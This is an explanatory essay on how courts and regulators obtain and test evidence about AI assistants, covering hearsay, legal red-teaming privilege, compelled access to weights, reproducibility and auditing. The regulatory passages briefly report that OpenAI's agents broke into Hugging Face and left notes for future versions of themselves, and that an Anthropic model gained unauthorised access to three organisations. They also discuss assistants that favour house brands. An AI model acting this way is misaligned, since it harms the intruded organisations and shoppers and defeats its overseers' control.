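In a US court, the obvious obstacle is the rule against hearsay, which excludes most out-of-court statements offered to prove that they are true. But a company's own statement is not hearsay when its opponent offers it, and neither is what its employees say about their work while they hold the job. If a developer's system card reports that its assistant favours the developer's products, a regulator suing that developer can put the card in evidence.

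Courts are also usually lenient about opinions in such statements. A court could admit an engineer's email estimating that the assistant costs rivals a tenth of their sales without a *Daubert* hearing, while an outside expert with the same estimate would have to defend the method. The company can still argue that the engineer was guessing.

The company can't use the same route for its own benefit. A card that reports no bias is hearsay if the company offers it as proof. The company could try the exception for business records, which covers records made at the time by someone with knowledge, as a regular practice of the business, unless the circumstances suggest they are untrustworthy. Automated tests that run every night fit this description fairly well. A report commissioned after the regulator's first letter does not. In 1943 the Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report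 as a business record for much the same reason. The company would have to call an expert who can answer questions about the test.

If the marketplace rents its model, the system card is the developer's statement, and the regulator cannot use it in the same way against the marketplace. But the regulator could offer the card to show that the marketplace had received a warning, which would help prove knowledge, often the harder thing to prove. The hearsay rule does not apply to that use, because it does not matter whether the warning was correct.

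### Testing through lawyers

A company that worries about creating such evidence can ask lawyers to run the tests. DLA Piper sells a service called legal red teaming, in which lawyers question an AI system directly and try to make it produce answers that break consumer protection, unfair competition, privacy and other laws. The firm says its clients have included Fortune 500 companies and that it has tested a virtual shopping assistant.

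The firm's website, *Your AI Legal Red Teaming Resource Center*, advertises "privileged, multidisciplinary testing". Its leaflet for retailers, *AI legal red teaming for retail companies*, offers forensic audits "all under attorney-client privilege". This privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients made to seek or give legal advice. A separate American doctrine protects work prepared for expected litigation, though an opponent with a substantial need can sometimes obtain the factual parts.

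Both protections are narrower than the advertisements may suggest. IAPP's *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* says that courts do not protect routine business testing just because a lawyer takes part. K&L Gates' *Generative AI Data, Attorney-Client Privilege, and the Work Product Doctrine* (2026) reports that courts are applying the traditional rules to material from generative AI, and that the result depends on how and why a company uses the tools, and on who uses them.

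DLA Piper's advice on testing is therefore in some tension with its marketing. The firm tells companies to build red teaming into product design, repeat it on a regular schedule and treat it as a normal development cost. That is sensible engineering, but the more routine the tests become, the harder it is to argue that companies run them to get legal advice.

Privilege also protects communications, not the underlying facts. A regulator may be unable to get the lawyers' memo about the battery assistant, but it can ask the assistant the same questions. It can also question the engineers about what the assistant does and request ordinary records of any changes they made.

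A company that relies on a favourable test also risks losing protection for its other tests. If it deliberately discloses one privileged report in a federal case, the court can order it to produce undisclosed material on the same subject when fairness requires considering the report and that material together. This partly addresses the worry that a company will run several tests and show only the best.

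In European Commission investigations, legal privilege is narrower still. It covers only communications with independent lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area, and the Court of Justice confirmed in 2010 that it excludes in-house counsel. A global company whose legal department runs the tests may therefore be able to withhold the results in the United States but not in a Commission investigation.

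### Does using the results discourage testing?

Companies argue that they will test less if regulators use the results against them. They do have an incentive to, because a test that finds manipulation creates a dated record that the company knew about it. Without such a record, the regulator may have to prove that the company should have known. Some American courts have accepted a version of this argument and protected hospitals' internal reviews of patient care, but most federal courts have refused to create a general privilege for self-criticism.

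Not testing also carries legal risk, as the FTC's cases against Rite Aid and Workado showed. According to DLA Piper's summary, the Justice Department's 2024 guidance directs prosecutors to consider whether a company assessed and managed the risks of its technology. A gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act would struggle to show that its ranking is fair without measuring it.

These pressures encourage companies to run obvious tests more than they encourage an engineer to investigate a vague suspicion that the assistant plays on shoppers' anxieties, because no regulator would have faulted the company for missing that problem. Companies may also keep testing but write less down, or publish blander system cards, which would leave outsiders worse informed.

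Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, if a company fixes its assistant after someone suffers harm, an opponent cannot use the fix to prove the company was at fault, though courts often admit the investigation that led to it. Colorado's AI Act, as DLA Piper described it in June 2025, went further by giving companies a defence for violations they found through red teaming and then corrected.

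That is a better answer than keeping all test results out of court. Secrecy would protect a company that found a bias and kept it for the revenue as much as one that fixed it within a week. A regulator can treat the two differently when it decides whether to sue and how large a penalty to seek, but only if it sees the results and their dates.

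## Can a regulator or court compel access to a model?

Regulators in the United States, the EU and Britain can force a company to hand over its test results. Fewer can demand the model itself, and the broadest power to do so comes from the EU's AI safety rules, which were not designed for competition cases. Rivals and consumers who bring their own lawsuits have a harder time, because they must explain to a judge why they need the material before they have seen it.

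### What each power reaches

| Power | Documents and answers | Data and code | The running system | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC civil investigative demand | Yes | Yes, as electronic files | Not mentioned | Arguably, as electronic files |
| FTC section 6(b) order | Written reports and answers | Only as far as the answers require | No | No |
| Digital Markets Act, Articles 21 and 23 | Yes, including information about testing | Yes | Access to IT systems during an inspection | Not named, but arguably data |
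| Digital Services Act, Articles 40, 69 and 72 | Yes | Yes | Access to IT systems during an inspection | Not named, but arguably data |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Yes | Yes | Yes, including changes to its internal state | Yes |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, section 69 | Yes | Yes | The CMA can order a demonstration or test | Not named |

A civil investigative demand is the FTC's main tool before it sues. It can require a company to produce documents, answer written questions or testify. The statute counts electronic files as documents, so the demand arguably covers model weights, which are stored as files. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, but the standard for enforcement is low. In *Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate on suspicion alone, or to assure itself that nobody is breaking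 the law. The demand has to be within the agency's authority, reasonably definite and relevant to the inquiry.

With a section 6(b) order, the FTC can make companies answer questions for a general study, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from users' engagement and how they test for negative effects before and after release. The FTC could learn from the answers which companies have already measured manipulation by their chatbots.

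Article 21 of the Digital Markets Act, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, lets the European Commission demand any data and algorithms, information about testing, and explanations of all these. The power extends beyond gatekeepers, so if a marketplace rents its model, the Commission can demand these from the developer too. "Information about testing" plainly covers existing test results, but Article 21 doesn't clearly let the Commission order a new test.

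Under Article 23, inspectors can enter the company's premises, copy records and ask staff to explain the algorithms. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, a company that defies a formal decision ordering access risks a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a turnover of €365 billion, that means a fine of up to €3.65 billion, plus up to €50 million for each day of delay.

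The Digital Services Act gives the Commission similar powers over the largest online platforms and search engines. Article 72, quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, lets it order access to their databases and algorithms. Article 69, the subject of *Power to conduct inspections*, lets it inspect their premises. Article 40 lets regulators ask a platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommendation systems, and lets approved researchers apply for data to study risks to society.

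Britain's section 69 is unusual because it lets the CMA order a company to generate information that does not exist yet. The CMA can require the company to change its usual conduct or to perform a specified demonstration or test. The power supports the CMA's digital markets work, which focuses on companies with strategic market status, such as Google in search. The CMA could, for example, order Google to hide its own hotel results from a random tenth of users and report what those users click on instead.

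### When the Commission can demand the weights

Under the AI Act, the European Commission normally starts by requesting documents. *Article 91* lets it ask for the documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model under *Article 92*, which mentions access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

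*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that those means can include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. An interpretability researcher needs that last type of access to suppress a signal and see whether the recommendation changes. The Commission can ask for everything the developer's employees can use, and possibly more. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

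The Commission can use this power only to evaluate compliance with the AI Act or to investigate a systemic risk. That may rule out investigating a biased shopping assistant, for which the power would otherwise be very useful. Manipulation could qualify if it were serious and widespread, because the code of practice for these models lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, but a slight preference for house-brand products almost certainly would not.

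### What authorities have asked for so far

Most known demands have been for documents and answers. In 2023 the FTC used a civil investigative demand to ask OpenAI, among other things, how it trained its models and dealt with false statements about people. In March 2024 the European Commission ordered Amazon and four other gatekeepers to preserve documents relevant to their compliance with the Digital Markets Act. The Commission was also looking into whether Amazon favoured its own brands.

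The Commission went further with X in January 2025, under the Digital Services Act. It requested internal documents about X's recommendation system, told X to preserve records of future changes to its algorithms and asked for access to some of its commercial APIs. API access would let the Commission gather its own data instead of relying on X's description. No authority is publicly known to have demanded a language model's weights for a competition or consumer case, and the CMA is not known to have ordered a test under section 69.

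Alabama is investigating OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The state wants to find out whether OpenAI violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), dated 24 August.

The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests. It asks OpenAI to name everyone involved in the testing and every employee who raised concerns about the safety of model testing, and to produce the related documents. It also asks for records of other intrusions, notes that agents apparently left for future versions of themselves, and documents showing the harm people suffered.

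None of the requests mentions weights or a live test. Request 7 seeks "all materials" relating to the unreleased model, which could include the weights if read literally. But the instructions call for page images on CD-ROM, DVD or an external hard drive, which suits emails much better than weights. OpenAI would also have a strong argument that the state doesn't need the weights to learn what its staff knew. The names of employees who raised concerns would be more useful for that purpose.

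The European Commission is looking into the same break-in and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported the inquiry on 14 October. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). These requests, the Commission's first under the AI Act, cover security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

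As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open them, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

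The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. The inquiry may show how quickly the Commission moves from examining documents to examining the model itself, but because it concerns safety, it will not decide whether either company harmed competition or misled consumers.

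### Can a regulator reuse what it has?

The FTC enforces both competition and consumer law, so it can generally use material from one investigation in the other. It can also share the material with state attorneys general who promise to keep it confidential and use it only for law enforcement.

EU law is stricter about how regulators use the information they collect. Article 36 of the Digital Markets Act restricts the Commission to using information collected under the Act for the Act's purposes, with narrow exceptions. For example, regulators can use a gatekeeper's description of how it profiles consumers to enforce data protection law. The Commission can exchange confidential information with national competition authorities, but only to coordinate enforcement. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act likewise lets regulators use data obtained under it only to check compliance with that Act.

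Under the AI Act, authorities must request only strictly necessary data and delete it once they no longer need it, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* sets out. If the AI Office examined a model for safety risks and found a hidden preference for the developer's products, the Commission could not simply include that finding in an Article 102 decision.

In *Dow Benelux*, a 1989 competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may open a new inquiry to check information it happened to find during an earlier one. The Commission must then obtain the evidence again under the law that governs the new inquiry. By then the company may have retrained the model or deleted the logs, so an early order to preserve them could decide the case. For AI systems, as opposed to general-purpose models, Article 74 of the AI Act requires national authorities to report potentially relevant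 findings to competition authorities every year.

Britain is more permissive. The Enterprise Act 2002 generally lets a public authority use the information it holds in carrying out any of its legal functions, so a test the CMA ordered in its digital markets work could support a consumer case.

A rival who sues may also benefit from a regulator's work, because national courts applying the EU's Digital Markets Act can ask the European Commission for information it holds. Hornkohl argues in *Transparency Unveiled* that access to information is crucial for private enforcement. If no regulator has investigated yet, the rival has to get the evidence from the company.

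### Asking for evidence you haven't seen

In US federal courts, the parties exchange evidence before trial through discovery. A claimant can request material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, the court weighs the likely benefit of the material against the burden of producing it. It also considers the importance of the issues, the money at stake, the parties' resources and their relative access to the information. Relative access should help anyone suing an AI company, since the company has nearly all the relevant information.

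*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, by Cen, Ismael and Zheng, describes a circular demand that often blocks claimants in practice. Suppose a rival battery seller asks for the assistant's system prompt. The marketplace replies that she has no evidence of anything improper in it. She can't get that evidence without the prompt, and the judge won't order the marketplace to produce the prompt without the evidence. Her case may end even earlier, because a complaint has to contain enough facts to make the claim plausible before discovery normally starts.

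A paired test is a good way for a rival to get evidence that supports a request for access. If she can show that changing only the brand name changes the model's recommendation, she has a specific reason to ask for the prompt and the logs. The New York Times did something similar before it sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, prompting the model until it reproduced passages from the newspaper's articles. But outside tests can't provide the evidence when it never reaches an outsider, for example when a provider serves its own app faster than its rivals' apps.

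A company can also argue that its system matters little because people make the decisions. In *Lokken*, patients' families accused the American insurer UnitedHealth of using a model to cut off care after hospital stays. UnitedHealth answered that the model was only a guide for doctors. The claim for breach of contract still went ahead, because the insurer's policies had promised that doctors would make the decisions. In *Mehrara*, a Canadian immigration case, the court accepted a comparable argument about software that organised applicants' files, and the applicant did not get the officers' working notes. A marketplace could say that its assistant only makes suggestions and the shopper decides. That may be a reasonable argument about harm, but it's a poor reason to withhold evidence of what the assistant suggests.

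### Two courts and one DNA program

Courts have disagreed about whether a description of a program can replace access to its source code. In *Chubbs* (2015), a California appeal court refused to give a criminal defendant the source code of TrueAllele, a program that calculates how likely it is that a DNA sample came from a particular person. The court thought the code was unnecessary because of the patents, articles and the defence expert's understanding of the method. It also relied on expert testimony and published validation studies.

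In *Pickett*, decided in 2021, a New Jersey appeal court granted access to TrueAllele's code under a protective order. It noted that the program's developer, Mark Perlin, had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies before it and had a financial interest in the result. He had also worked with the people who wrote the seventh. The court reasoned that it would be circular to refuse an independent check because the developer's own studies were favourable.

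The defence also had the example of FST, a similar DNA program. Experts who audited its code had found that it discarded some less informative parts of the DNA, a step missing from the published description of its method. Discarding them could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty than the evidence justified.

*Pickett* is the more persuasive decision because two programs can follow the same published method and still behave differently. Two shopping assistants can also behave differently even if both makers promise "relevant" recommendations. A judge might still be less willing to order access in a dispute over batteries than in a criminal case, where the defendant could lose his freedom.

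The Wisconsin Supreme Court had taken a narrower view in *Loomis* in 2016. Eric Loomis objected to a judge's use of COMPAS, a program that estimates a person's risk of reoffending, when sentencing him. The court allowed its use even though the formula was secret. Loomis could check the answers he had given and challenge the score, and earlier studies had found the program reasonably accurate. But the court required a written warning to judges about the program's limits, including that it relies on group data and that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population.

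Cen and colleagues object that one person's inputs and score can't show whether the score reflects that person or a group he belongs to. A shopper who sees a single recommendation has the same problem. But unlike Loomis, a tester can ask a public shopping assistant thousands of questions, so the case for compelling access to the model is weaker there unless the company disputes what caused the results.

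### The New York Times and OpenAI's data

The best-documented dispute over access to a language model is *The New York Times Co. v. Microsoft Corp.*, a copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI. The newspaper and other publishers wanted to know whether their articles were in the training data. OpenAI set up two virtual machines (simulated computers) where the publishers' lawyers and experts could search the data.

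In November 2024 the publishers reported that their programs and search results on one of the machines had disappeared. They blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed the way the publishers had used the machines. The publishers said they had spent more than 150 hours on the work and that OpenAI was better placed to search its own data. They then asked OpenAI to admit or deny a long list of specific facts, which OpenAI counted as nearly 500 million requests and called unreasonable.

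According to Cen and colleagues, the eventual solution was for OpenAI to search for web addresses and six-word sequences that the publishers provide. This saves the publishers much of the work, but it can miss articles that other sites paraphrased or republished in short excerpts. A competition authority that lets a company search its own logs would face a similar problem. For example, a search for the house brand's name would not find conversations in which the assistant never mentioned a rival.

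The publishers also wanted records of what ChatGPT had told its users. In 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. Sam Altman objected on privacy grounds and called for an "AI privilege". OpenAI eventually lost its attempt to withhold a sample of 20 million conversations, from which it had to remove identifying details. It had said that 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, which would still leave about 2,000 conversations.

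A sample like this would be even more useful in a case about a shopping assistant, because requests for battery advice are common and a much smaller sample would contain plenty of them. It would also counter the objection that real shoppers don't ask the tester's questions.

### A test for deciding who gets what

Cen and colleagues call the general problem the "privatization of proof", because companies that control the evidence end up deciding what anyone can prove. They list seven things these companies have and their opponents usually lack: the model, the data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. The last three get less attention in arguments about access, but a small battery company that won a copy of the weights might have no one to study them and no hardware to run them on.

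Their most practical idea is that one form of access can often replace another. A company that wants to protect its source code could offer design documents, internal test results and supervised testing. If it refuses to release a whole dataset, it could provide a representative sample. This works only when both forms would help settle the same question, such as whether the prompt causes the bias.

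They turn this idea into a three-step test that a court could use to settle a dispute over access. The court first compares what each side has. The request fails if the claimant can already prove her claim or couldn't prove it even with everything the company has.

In the second step, the court compares two ratios. The benefit of access is what the claimant would have to spend to obtain something equivalent herself. The risk is the company's expected loss from granting access, which takes into account both the size of the loss and its likelihood. The request passes if

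requested benefit / requested risk ≥ minimum benefit / minimum risk

where "minimum" refers to the least access needed to reproduce the problem behind the claim.

Suppose the rival seller would have to spend $50 million to build a comparable assistant, and the least access she needs to the real one is supervised testing. If there is a 1% chance that the tests leak something worth $20 million, the expected loss is $200,000, and the minimum ratio is $50 million divided by $200,000, or 250.

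| What the rival requests | Benefit | Expected loss | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tests | $50 million | $200,000 | 250 | Passes |
| Tests and a sample of logs | $60 million | $230,000 | 261 | Passes |
| A copy of the weights | $50 million | $50 million | 1 | Fails |

The logs pass because collecting similar data would cost her another $10 million, while handing over the logs adds only $30,000 to the expected loss. The weights fail because the example assumes a 5% chance of a leak that would cost the company $1 billion, which is an expected loss of $50 million.

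In the third step, the company can propose an alternative, such as a sandbox, staged access or different material. The alternative must be just as useful for proving the claim and can't have a worse ratio. A company that puts secrecy above everything else could even let the court draw an unfavourable conclusion from the missing evidence.

The test usefully makes a company put a figure on a risk it might otherwise only assert. But both sides would hire experts to argue about the figures, and the most important ones, such as the chance of a leak, are mostly guesses. The ratio also leaves out how much an item would help prove the claim. A huge file of toothbrush sales might be expensive to reproduce and safe to hand over, so it would improve the ratio without providing any evidence about batteries. Judges would still need the ordinary rule of relevance to keep it out. The test is a proposal,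 and no court is known to have adopted it.

### Secrets, privacy, security and cost

Companies most often object that access would expose trade secrets. US courts usually address this with a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. For source code, these orders often allow only outside lawyers and approved experts to read it, on a computer with no internet connection.

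EU law also treats secrecy as a reason to limit the audience. Margoni and King (2026) write in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that "sensitive information flows to narrower audiences under confidentiality". Under the Commission's rules for AI Act cases, if OpenAI were under investigation and the file contained a competitor's secrets, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts could see the unredacted documents. The Commission could also require them to read the documents on its premises. These arrangements answer most of the objection, although an expert who has seen a ranking formula will still know it and may later work for a competitor.

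Users' privacy is a stronger objection than companies sometimes make it sound, because people tell chatbots about their health, money and relationships. Removing names doesn't always protect them, because other details in a conversation can identify them. A regulator investigating battery recommendations could reduce the problem by asking only for conversations about batteries and having the company remove everything else. It would have to check that the company had not withheld unfavorable conversations, perhaps by inspecting a small random sample of the excluded ones.

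Security matters most for weights, because anyone who steals them can run the model. The Commission's rules require its outside experts to maintain security protocols. An authority can reduce the risk further by working on the company's own computers, but the company could then watch every query and prepare the model for the test. The rules therefore let the Commission require the developer to stop logging the Commission's access when necessary to protect the evaluation.

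A court can control costs by ordering a sample first. In *Zubulake*, an employment case from 2003, the bank UBS said it would be too expensive to recover old emails from 94 backup tapes. The judge ordered it to restore five of them to see whether they contained anything useful. They did, and the judge later allowed the restoration of the rest but made the claimant pay a quarter of the cost. A court could likewise order a company to produce 1,000 conversations from a shopping assistant's logs before deciding whether the claimant needs a million.

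Neutral experts could help with several of these objections. US federal judges can appoint their own, though they rarely do. When the European Commission chooses an expert for an AI Act evaluation, it has to consider any ownership, staff or resources the expert shares with AI companies, and any contracts with them from at least the previous 12 months. It may be hard to find people who know enough about the leading models and have never worked for the companies that make them.

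Supervised testing will often be the best compromise for a shopping assistant. The regulator's expert writes the questions, and the company runs them on the real system while the expert watches. Each side should keep a full copy of the results on its own computers, which would have prevented the publishers' dispute with OpenAI over who had deleted what data. The expert should be able to change the system prompt and the product list, and the company should not see the questions in advance.

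## Can the test be repeated, and does it describe the deployed system?

After a supervised test of the shopping assistant, the regulator and the company have the same record of its answers. The company can still object that the assistant would answer differently tomorrow, or that the shoppers who complained in the spring had used a different version.

Cases rarely require a test to reproduce an answer word for word. If the alleged deception is a single answer, a dated copy of it is enough. If the allegation is a pattern, such as favouring the house brand, the regulator needs a rate that other experts can reproduce. To get a penalty or compensation for a past period, it must also link that rate to the version shoppers used. The link matters less if the regulator only wants an order about how the assistant behaves from now on.

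Two good tests won't produce exactly the same rate. In the earlier paired test, the house brand won 58% of trials, with an effective sample of 345. A second expert who ran an equally large test with new questions could get a rate from about 51% to 65% by chance. If the company's expert got 53%, that result alone would be consistent with no bias, but it wouldn't contradict the regulator's 58%. Together the two tests give 55.5%, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 59%, which still excludes an even split.

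### Why the same question gets different answers

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a chatbot chooses each token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same question should produce the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The company gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

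Rounding can make a model answer the same prompt differently. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,230. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that token.

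Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slows the model. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a similar option for SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running models. If a court wants exact reruns, an expert can therefore produce them with a preserved copy of an assistant's model, but usually not by querying the live service.

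Differences due to server load should mostly average out over a large test. The program that runs the model is a bigger concern, because it can push a rate in one direction. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open models on several such programs, with the same weights, prompts, settings and hardware. The largest gap in their main experiment was for a small reasoning model, which solved 78.5% of a set of maths problems with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama. For a bigger model, the highest and lowest scores on the same problems differed by less than 0.1 points. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also significantly change a model's responses, especially for reasoning models.

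A paired test is partly protected from the effects of software differences, because the tester runs both versions of each question on the same software. A simple rate, such as the share of goodbyes that a companion app answers manipulatively, is less protected. If the company reruns a test of that rate on its own servers and gets a lower figure, the software may explain part of the difference. Both experts should therefore report which software they used. Pape and colleagues analysed 35,000 machine-learning publications and found that researchers rarely report this.

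The wording of a question also changes the answer, as the dispute over "Made in the USA" products showed. Shoppers phrase questions in many ways, and a bias that appears with only some phrasings still affects shoppers who use those phrasings. So the expert should report results for each phrasing as well as the average.

Personalisation can also change what a model recommends. In the experiment with sponsored flights, models recommended the expensive flight more often to customers who seemed well off. An assistant with a memory can also add details from earlier conversations to the model's input, so someone who once praised the house brand may get different advice than a new customer would. Fresh accounts are best for isolating the effect of a brand name, but to estimate what shoppers were told, the expert needs accounts with realistic histories or, better, the company's logs of what the model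 received.

### Models that change without notice

A test in October may describe a different model from the one shoppers used in March, even if the name is the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints (models as offered by a particular provider) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave for the first token of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, but a sudden, large shift in their averages suggests something has changed.

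They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the providers. None were at OpenAI, where they tracked 19 endpoints. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't answer, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes come at random at that rate, an endpoint has about a 35% chance of changing at least once in six months. Rates differed widely between providers, though, and 34 of the 37 changes affected models with openly available weights. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new server software. A detected change is a good reason to ask the company what it changed, but it doesn't prove that the assistant's advice changed.

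The later *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), works without these probabilities, which most endpoints don't provide. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are nearly tied, so that even a tiny change in the model affects which one it produces. Daily checks of 53 endpoints found lasting changes at 8 of them within 23 days. A public notice confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider Together AI had redirected requests for an old model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, to an entirely different one with about twice as many weights. An expert who used the old name after the redirect would have tested the wrong model.

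Some changes affect only part of a service. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model. They also cite three incidents that year when the version of Grok on X ran with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed these on rogue employees or a bad update. A regulator who tests an assistant on a single afternoon could easily miss such a change or mistake its effects for normal behaviour. Spreading the queries over several days and accounts reduces both risks.

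When a developer retires a model, outsiders can no longer test it. A marketplace that rents the model cannot test it either, unless the developer has kept a copy and agrees to run it.

### Do two interfaces serve the same model?

An expert may need to check whether a company's test copy matches its public service, or whether today's model matches last spring's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced a statistical test for this. The expert sends the same prompts to both interfaces several times and counts how many tokens match, position by position, in each pair of answers to the same prompt. The distance between interfaces A and B is then

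average matches within A + average matches within B − 2 × average matches between A and B

Suppose two answers from A share 30 tokens on average, two from B share 28, and one from each share 24. The distance is 30 + 28 − (2 × 24), or 10. To test whether chance could explain this distance, a computer shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a distance of 10 or more, the expert concludes that the interfaces differ.

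The test typically caught 77.4% of altered models, such as ones compressed to save money, using about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

Passing the test is only weak evidence that two models are the same, because the test often misses real alterations. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test to check unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass does not certify that a reseller is serving the right model. A failure can have an innocent cause, such as a different temperature or a default system prompt.

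*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is meant to allow for such differences. It uses the claimed model's weights to calculate how unlikely each response would be if that model had written it. It then finds the temperature at which the whole set looks most typical, and counts the responses that still look very unusual. The threshold for suspicion comes from running the same procedure on the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

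On 26 ordinary endpoints, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a different model wrote 10% of the responses, the test detected the substitution with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Mei and colleagues calibrated two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, for the same range of honest configurations. After that calibration, the older tests never detected the main substitutes in the short-answer comparisons.

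The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one setting, with long answers from the developer's own platform, the detection rate never rose above 7%. This is a problem for a regulator, which often needs to distinguish an earlier release from the current one.

The method also requires the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most leading commercial models. But a regulator with a preserved copy could apply the same idea to old logs. If the company says the copy is the version that served shoppers in March, the expert can give the copy the full inputs from March and check whether the recorded answers look typical of its output.

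A difference between two versions may not matter to the case. If the March and October versions both choose the house brand about 58% of the time in a paired test, the company gains little by proving that they differ in other ways.

### When the auditor changes the test along the way

An expert who notices something odd in the assistant's advice about chargers will naturally ask more about chargers and stop once the result looks convincing. With ordinary statistics, stopping this way invalidates the result. If there is no bias, a tester who checks the data at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level will still report one about 14% of the time. With unlimited checks, a false result is eventually certain. A judge who asks about the error rate under *Daubert* should therefore also ask when the expert decided to stop.

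*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by treating the audit as a series of bets against the claim that the system works properly for every sizeable group of inputs. Suppose the company says that its assistant doesn't favour the house brand in any major product category. The expert starts with 1 point and bets that the assistant does favour it. Each time the house brand wins a paired trial, the expert multiplies the score by 1.5, and each time it loses, by 0.5.

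If the assistant is impartial, the score does not grow on average, because the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the expert continues. Ten wins and one loss in chargers would bring the score to 1.5¹⁰ × 0.5, or about 29, so the expert could stop there and reject the company's claim at the 5% level. The expert may choose each category based on earlier results but must draw a new question for every trial, because repeating one template would bring back the problem of clustering.

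Zhou and colleagues tried several versions of this approach on a real system that used a language model to extract facts, such as a patient's housing situation, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human reviewers in 88% of cases overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% by category. Their automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In a separate simulation, an auditor who already knew where the weakness was needed only 15 to 25 cases to prove it existed.

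Such an audit proves that a problem exists somewhere. It can't establish an average rate, because the auditor deliberately looks for bad cases. Eleven trials with chargers might support a finding that the company's claim of impartiality is false, but not an estimate of how many shoppers received biased advice.

Passing the audit also does not prove that the system is sound, unless the auditor is good enough to find existing problems. In the simulation, weak auditors often passed systems with known faults. A company that offers a clean audit as evidence of compliance should expect questions about how thoroughly the auditor looked.

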